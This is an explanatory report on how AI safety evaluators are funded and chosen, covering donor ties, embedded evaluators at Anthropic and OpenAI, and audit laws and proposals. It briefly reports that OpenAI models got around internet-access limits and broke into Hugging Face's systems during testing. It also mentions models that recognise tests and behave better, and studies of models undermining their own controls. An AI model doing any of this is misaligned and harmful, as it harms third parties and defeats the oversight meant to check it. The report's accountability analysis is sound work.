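Coefficient Giving is the largest example. Its main funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

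METR appears to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, which funded the organisation it grew out of. But Gyges notes that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

METR's ban on donations from AI developers' employees does not cover investors either. Some of METR's donors give on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. The rule would stop a junior Anthropic engineer from giving $500, but not a fund whose backer invested in the company early. The rule is still worthwhile because employees have much closer ties to a developer, but the size of a donor's stake also matters.

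Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its scoring method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, as a critic of these ties would predict, but SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Neither is strong evidence about whether the ties bias the scores, since Anthropic may deserve first place and its lowered score may still be too generous.

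Some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and Bak-Coleman expected people to point this out in reply. These donors no longer gain personally, but the charity still has more to give away if the developer does well. An evaluator that hopes for a grant therefore has an indirect interest in the developer's share price, much as Epoch AI does through its own investments.

It is also unclear which way a donor's views would push an evaluator. Many people fund AI safety work because they think AI could be catastrophic. They may prefer evaluators who share that fear, which could lead to reports that overstate the danger. Donors with Anthropic shares might welcome findings that make the whole industry look risky and Anthropic look more careful than its rivals. The comparison with oil companies doesn't account for this, because few BP investors also fund people who warn that oil companies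 may end civilisation.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. Evaluators may not know what their donors own, but they could ask. A rule could require anyone who supplies more than 5% of an evaluator's income to declare any holdings in AI developers. This would cover the donors who matter most and exempt small donors.

### Whether a tie has changed a finding

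No study appears to have shown that an AI safety evaluator reached a different conclusion because of who funded it, whom its staff knew or where they hoped to work next. Bak-Coleman and Gyges document these ties and argue that they make the evaluators' independence hard to believe. This is a serious complaint about trust, but they don't measure bias. Better evidence of bias comes from doctors and factory auditors, though their financial ties to companies were much more direct than an evaluator's connection to shares held by its donor's donor.

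Researchers could start with SaferAI's scores by asking raters with no link to Anthropic's investors to apply the same 65 criteria to the same twelve companies, using the same documents with the names removed as far as possible. If Anthropic's lead over its rivals shrank, that would suggest SaferAI had scored it too generously. Private assessments are harder to test this way, because a developer would have to give a second team with different funders access to everything the first team saw.

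## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anyone can score a developer's published documents, but only someone inside the company can see how it trains a model and what its staff do with it before release. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, organizations whose staff work inside the developer. Anthropic then hired a consultancy that also sells Anthropic's products, and OpenAI admitted four groups on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

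### From testing finished models to working on site

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors and restricts the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

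OpenAI's models had recently gotten around limits on internet access during internal testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development.

METR had already tried working on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitored its AI agents, and found several. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

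In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. He argued that outsiders need to verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord, as described, is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could keep it without giving evaluators that level of access.

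### The open letter's conditions

On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter sets five minimum conditions.

| Condition | What the letter asks for |
|---|---|
| Independence | No AI developer owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control. |
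| Different viewpoints | The developer embeds several organisations and lets them say where they disagree. |
| Transparency | Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can speak freely to the developer's board. Redactions protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. |
| Protection from retaliation | Unflattering findings don't lead to lawsuits or a loss of funding. |
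| Access | Evaluators see what the developer's own highly privileged employees see, and can talk candidly with staff one to one. |

Some signatories had an interest in these rules, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. OpenAI chose both organisations for its pilot two months later. A ban on other significant business with developers would exclude many large consultancies that might compete for this work. But the ban is sensible whoever benefits. For much the same reason, American law restricts what else credit-rating agencies can sell to the companies they rate.

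### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The work includes testing safeguards, assessing whether models behave as Anthropic intends, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

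Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the sum of these amounts. The money is for "building capacity in this area", which doesn't specify how much of Anthropic's investment will go to Accenture.

Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. That is a fair reason for Anthropic to pay an evaluator itself for now, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator should be a business partner.

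In December 2025 Anthropic announced a commercial deal with Accenture. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic's largest deployment to date. The two companies also formed a business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients and planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture is therefore a major customer of the company it evaluates, and it also makes money when other organisations adopt Claude.

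Anthropic chose Accenture because the consultancy helps businesses and governments use AI in many industries, and so understands what happens to models in practice. This experience could help Faculty find problems that a research group would miss. Accenture can also assign many more people to the work than METR can.

### How the deal measures up to the letter

The deal fails the letter's condition on independence, because Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were weak, Accenture's consultants would find it harder to persuade a bank to install Claude. Pooled funding would not solve this, since Accenture would still profit from selling Claude even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

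Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could survive losing Anthropic's fees much more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing its main funder. It could therefore meet Anthropic's own test of financial independence and still fail the letter's test, because it may have a lot to gain from Anthropic without depending on it.

Anthropic does better at drawing on different viewpoints. Besides Faculty, it works with the outside evaluators METR and SecureBio, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations. Another evaluator might notice if Faculty softened its findings, provided both were looking at the same part of the company.

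The access Anthropic describes comes close to what was requested in the letter. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions about their release, and speak directly to staff. But the request was for the access of a highly privileged employee, and an ordinary employee may see much less than a senior safety researcher.

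The deal does little to protect Accenture from retaliation. The letter calls for arrangements that assure evaluators they will keep their funding after a harsh report, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly and could also end the commercial partnership. A binding five-year contract would protect Accenture better than an expectation of investment.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that many details of the deal were undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. How far the deal meets the transparency condition depends on those details.

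Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, those inspectors work for the government's nuclear regulator, so the plant neither chooses nor pays them. Accenture's position is closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat before the reform, when factories chose and paid their own auditors. Unlike Accenture, though, those auditors did not also have a business selling the products of the companies they assessed.

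### METR's team at Anthropic

In October, a METR team gained employee-like access to Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions.

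Anthropic can still remove evidence. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for the November assessment. This right is broader than the letter allows, since non-public information isn't necessarily a trade secret or dangerous. Anthropic said it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help rivals speed up theirs. But the redactions kept readers from judging the evidence for themselves. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

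### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce each have a different task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception.

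METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will set its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring.

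Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. His post cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may mean that Goodfire values its independence, but the company also knows that OpenAI might make another offer.

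Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Both are therefore in a better financial position than Accenture to report bad news. OpenAI can still influence the assessments, because it chose the organisations and must approve each member of Transluce's team. It screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns, but the same power could be used to keep out a known critic.

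OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect a developer's secrets, because an evaluator who has seen OpenAI's training methods could be valuable to a rival. A rule that only delayed moves to rivals would not address an evaluator's hope of getting a job at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI can remove from a report

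Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can read it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. In a summary quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The people requesting a redaction may find it hard to tell whether they want to protect confidential information or hide an unfavorable finding, because an embarrassing fact about training is usually confidential too. The research on self-serving bias suggests that they could sincerely overestimate the need for secrecy.

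Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its team will have access to at least one. This undercuts much of the case for embedding evaluators, which was that the public knows too little about what models do before release. If Transluce found serious deception in an internal model and none in the released ones, its public report would cover only the released ones.

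Despite the restriction, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee. These terms come close to meeting the letter's condition on access to the board. The committee can act on warnings that the public never sees, but outsiders couldn't tell if it ignored them.

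### Using what employees say

Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement.

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a safety monitor was off for two days during training, and the evaluator asks OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI agrees, the report can include the claim. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator can look for proof in the monitoring records. An evaluator who can't see those records has to leave the claim out, but can say that OpenAI declined a request for an attestation and explain how this limits the conclusions.

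There is a good argument for the rule. An engineer may be mistaken or may know about only one of several monitors, and a formal statement, unlike a remark over lunch, commits the company to an answer. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that only its employees can support. It may also expose the source. If only three people knew that the monitor was off, OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that one of them probably talked.

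In October OpenAI fired three safety and alignment staff, including Tomasz Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not permit, and say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during that investigation. The letter gives only their side. They also warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

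The pilot's rules are clearer but restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with a serious concern would often have to tell the company before discussing it, which is far from the candid conversations that the open letter asks for.

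### The right to describe the limits

Evaluators at both companies can tell readers about many of the restrictions on their work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

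A made-up example shows how much a reader can learn from a notice that evidence was redacted. Suppose a piece of evidence is equally likely to be reassuring or damaging, and the developer redacts 20% of reassuring evidence but 60% of damaging evidence. A reader who learns of a redaction should raise the chance that the evidence was damaging from 50% to 75% (60 in 80). A reader who doesn't know the evidence existed has no reason to change their mind. The notice also gives the developer a reason to redact less, because unnecessary redactions now make the developer look worse.

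But if the developer redacts 40% of both kinds, the notice leaves the reader at 50%. Readers don't know a real developer's rates, so they can't tell how suspicious to be of one redaction. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can say how far it supports the conclusions, but readers must then trust the evaluator's judgment.

Like a disclosure rule, the right to describe limits lets readers discount a report but doesn't give the evaluator the missing records. It also works only if evaluators know what to ask for, because they can't list a request for a document they don't know exists.

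### Is this what Altman promised?

Altman promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but calls it a retreat from Altman's pledge. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the pilot as keeping the promises in the White House accord.

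The complaints grew in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that it might not be able to reach a definitive finding.

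The table compares OpenAI's pilot with both of Anthropic's arrangements.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | METR, mainly from donations; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment, and METR says it has accepted no money from AI companies; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and workspace |
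| Access | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Employee-like, according to Anthropic | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the task |
| Other business ties | Accenture is a major customer and sales partner | METR accepts free model use | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| Editorial control | Reporting rules were unsettled in September | METR writes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact non-public information | Transluce and Apollo write their reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

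There is a reasonable case for starting small. Charnock and colleagues note that people working on site may see sensitive information by accident, and that assessments take up staff time. A short pilot lets both sides learn which records matter and which security rules are workable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce says both sides plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

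Anthropic's experience supports the idea that a small start can lead to more. It went from one METR employee for three weeks in March to a team of six with employee-like access in October. But this also weakens OpenAI's excuse, because Anthropic gave METR this access about a month after Amodei's pledge, when it had no agreed standards to follow either.

A narrow pilot can also mislead the public. Most people who hear that independent evaluators are working inside OpenAI won't read which models, records and employees were off limits. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to whatever evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Once Transluce publishes how OpenAI responded to its requests, readers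 can compare that with the access OpenAI grants in 2027.

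## Laws and proposals on who pays and who picks AI evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, so the companies could set most of the terms. A law could require a developer to accept outsiders it would rather keep out. As of December 2026, Illinois was the only US state that required developers to hire an outside auditor, though Congress was considering bills that would go much further.

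### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it takes effect in January 2027 and borrows much from laws in California and New York. The Illinois law requires an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the California and New York laws only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

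The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year an auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, because a developer could pass by following a weak safety plan, provided the plan met the Act's requirements.

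Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill was signed, adds that neither may have any other financial interest in the other and that the fee may not depend on the result. Under that wording, Accenture probably could not audit Anthropic while selling Claude to its own clients. But even an auditor on a fixed fee has a reason to please the developer, because it wants to be hired again the next year. If an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years, a harsh first report puts $8 million in later fees at risk.

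The public will see a redacted report that explains what kind of material is missing and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, so a court could presumably demand it after an accident.

### Europe's code and the proposals in Washington

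The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to testing them themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through a full assessment, or if they searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

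The developer appoints the evaluators, and the code creates no separate fund to pay them. The developer reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, and publishes a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Under the code, signatories promise not to retaliate against outsiders for testing a released model and publishing what they find, as long as the outsiders follow certain rules.

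In the United States, the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promise is voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep the promise by signing a contract on the last day. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

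The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not specify who would pay for the evaluators or how much of their work the public would see.

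Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would probably not be in place until the middle of 2028.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer sees everything; the public sees a redacted report |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | No separate fund, so usually the developer | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
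| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Not specified in the sponsors' announcement | The government; public access not specified in the announcement |

### Licensed verifiers that developers hire

Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. Under the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, the largest developers would be assessed every six months.

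AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea of private verifiers to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology, and competition to push them to keep their standards current.

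If developers choose the verifier, however, competition may also reward leniency, which is AI Frontiers' main objection. The legal benefits of a certificate can make this worse. Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. A company that wants that protection has a reason to look for a verifier likely to certify it.

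Sources disagree on whether a similar Californian bill, SB 813, became law. Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted in September 2026, as a voluntary scheme for recognising IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that it failed, but the version it describes would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, so the two sources may be discussing different versions of the bill.

Anthropic has said that it would prefer evaluators to be paid with pooled or government money, but it has also pitched Congress a bill that would let developers pay them directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and their pay could not depend on their findings. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. This would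 stop a developer from keeping the most alarming findings to itself, but the developer could still pay the evaluators who decide which findings are that serious.

Defenders of licensing can reply that a government can take a licence away, as a bill in Ohio would allow if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But someone has to notice the problem before the government can act on it. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but false reports were common until re-checks began. Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar re-checks for AI, with an oversight body examining the most important evaluations and some chosen at random.

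A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would have risked little beyond losing its licence.

### Insurers with money at stake

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to inspect models closely and charge more for risky ones. Companies have little need to insure against harm they don't have to pay for, so the SAFE draft would help such a market by making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties.

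Relying on insurers works least well for disasters larger than they could cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. A $5 million inspection that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 million in damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it. The insurer would also have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

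A law could require developers to carry more insurance, which several insurers could share. Alternatively, the government could insure the largest losses and charge developers for it. Small accidents may also have the same causes as large ones, so an insurer that prices the small ones carefully could discourage both. Insurance seems best suited to harms that are common enough to price, such as a faulty AI agent deleting a client's records. But even for these harms, an insurer has little reason to publish what it finds, and outsiders might learn only the premium.

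### Grading how thorough an audit was

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and others, addresses a different problem. The word "audited" can describe almost any amount of checking, so the paper proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

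A grade shows how thorough an audit was, but a developer could still hire a lenient auditor to do a thorough one, so the grades would also need rules on independence, such as the cooling-off periods that the same paper recommends. Still, if OpenAI's narrow pilot and METR's work at Anthropic each had a grade, far fewer people would assume that "embedded" meant the same thing in both places.

### A fund that never sees the findings

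Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Under their plan, an oversight body would decide which IVOs are qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect fees from developers, assign the IVOs and pay them.

The developer has already paid its fee, which depends on how much evaluation its models are likely to need. One precedent is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It can take legal action against companies that don't pay. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory levy removes the risk that developers will stop paying. They could still lobby for a small budget, and there are few enough of them to do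 it together.

The administrator now invites IVOs to bid. Each submits a plan listing the question it would answer, its methods and the evidence it needs. Before comparing prices, a committee rejects bids that lack the necessary expertise or security. The developer may comment on the request for bids, which gives it a chance to narrow the question. It may also object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. The developer can't name a replacement, but in a field this small, two successful objections might leave only one candidate.

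The chosen IVO asks for records, access to the model and interviews with staff. If the developer refuses a request, it has to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator makes a binding decision. This may be the developer's best opportunity to exert pressure, because delay alone can help the developer. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a six-week dispute could last for most of the time that a model is the company's newest. They propose letting the IVO report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This works only if regulators and customers treat such a report as bad news.

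During their work, evaluators meet people at the developer who could later hire them, but the plan doesn't include a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job there. It does require evaluators to step aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the developer, and it bars IVOs from selling advice to the developer or fixing the problems they find.

The payment is much better protected. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing its data collection, and never sees the findings, so it can't reward a favorable report or an alarming one. But the administrator is part of the oversight body, which does see the findings and reviews the quality of the work. Credible complaints can trigger these reviews, which influence who gets future assignments. A developer that disliked a report could complain about the methods and hope that the IVO got less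 work.

The developer and the oversight body then receive the full report. The developer can fix a problem and have it retested, or dispute a finding before a panel of other IVOs. A protected reserve pays for the panel, and neither the developer nor the original IVO can veto its work. Any unresolved dispute stays on the record. The public gets a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limitations. The developer can exert pressure one last time, over what counts as confidential. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much protection company secrets need during an evaluation.

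Most of the bodies in this plan don't exist or lack the authority to do this work. Gujarat had much less to build because its existing pollution regulator could take over assigning the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages as evaluation methods improve. Stages make sense for testing standards, but a legislature could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators without waiting for better methods.

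### Evaluators employed by the government

A government can also employ evaluators itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. Taxpayers could pay for it, or developers could pay fees, as American drug companies have done since 1992 to fund the government's review of their products.

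The same document discusses a proposed framework under which a developer could benefit from a weak agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A developer that wanted less scrutiny would only have to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget.

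The government can also put pressure on CAISI. According to FedScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, and Congress has not formally authorised it. The Great American AI Act would have authorised it and provided $100 million a year for three years. An administration that wants its country's companies to stay ahead, or wants to use their models in its own agencies, may not welcome a report that one of those models is unsafe. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to block a release.

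Congress could reduce this pressure by fixing CAISI's budget for several years and requiring it to publish its findings. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to keep their oversight body outside government, to protect it from political shifts and avoid limits on salaries. Someone would still need to appoint a private body's leaders, so some of the political pressure would shift to those appointments.

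Being part of the government doesn't guarantee access either. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data about an algorithm the agency used. The agency relied on an outside developer to fulfill such requests and failed to provide complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. A law that gives public evaluators a right to information therefore has to apply to the company that holds the information.

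### Who would do the work

All of these designs need qualified evaluators. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each model needs six evaluators for the whole two months. That would keep 30 people busy all year, nearly as many as METR's staff of about 35. If two organisations examined each model so that they could disagree in public, the work would take 60 people. Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to examine how schools, employers and others use AI, which would require many more people with different expertise.

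Money looks less scarce. At $500,000 a year per person, 30 evaluators would cost $15 million a year, not counting computing. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year, on average, in its evaluation work with Accenture alone.

Training would enlarge the pool of evaluators, but someone also has to check that the new ones are competent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest using a method from forensic laboratories, mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work. For example, an evaluator might receive a model with a known flaw without being told it was a test. Evaluators who missed the flaw would need more training, regardless of who paid them.
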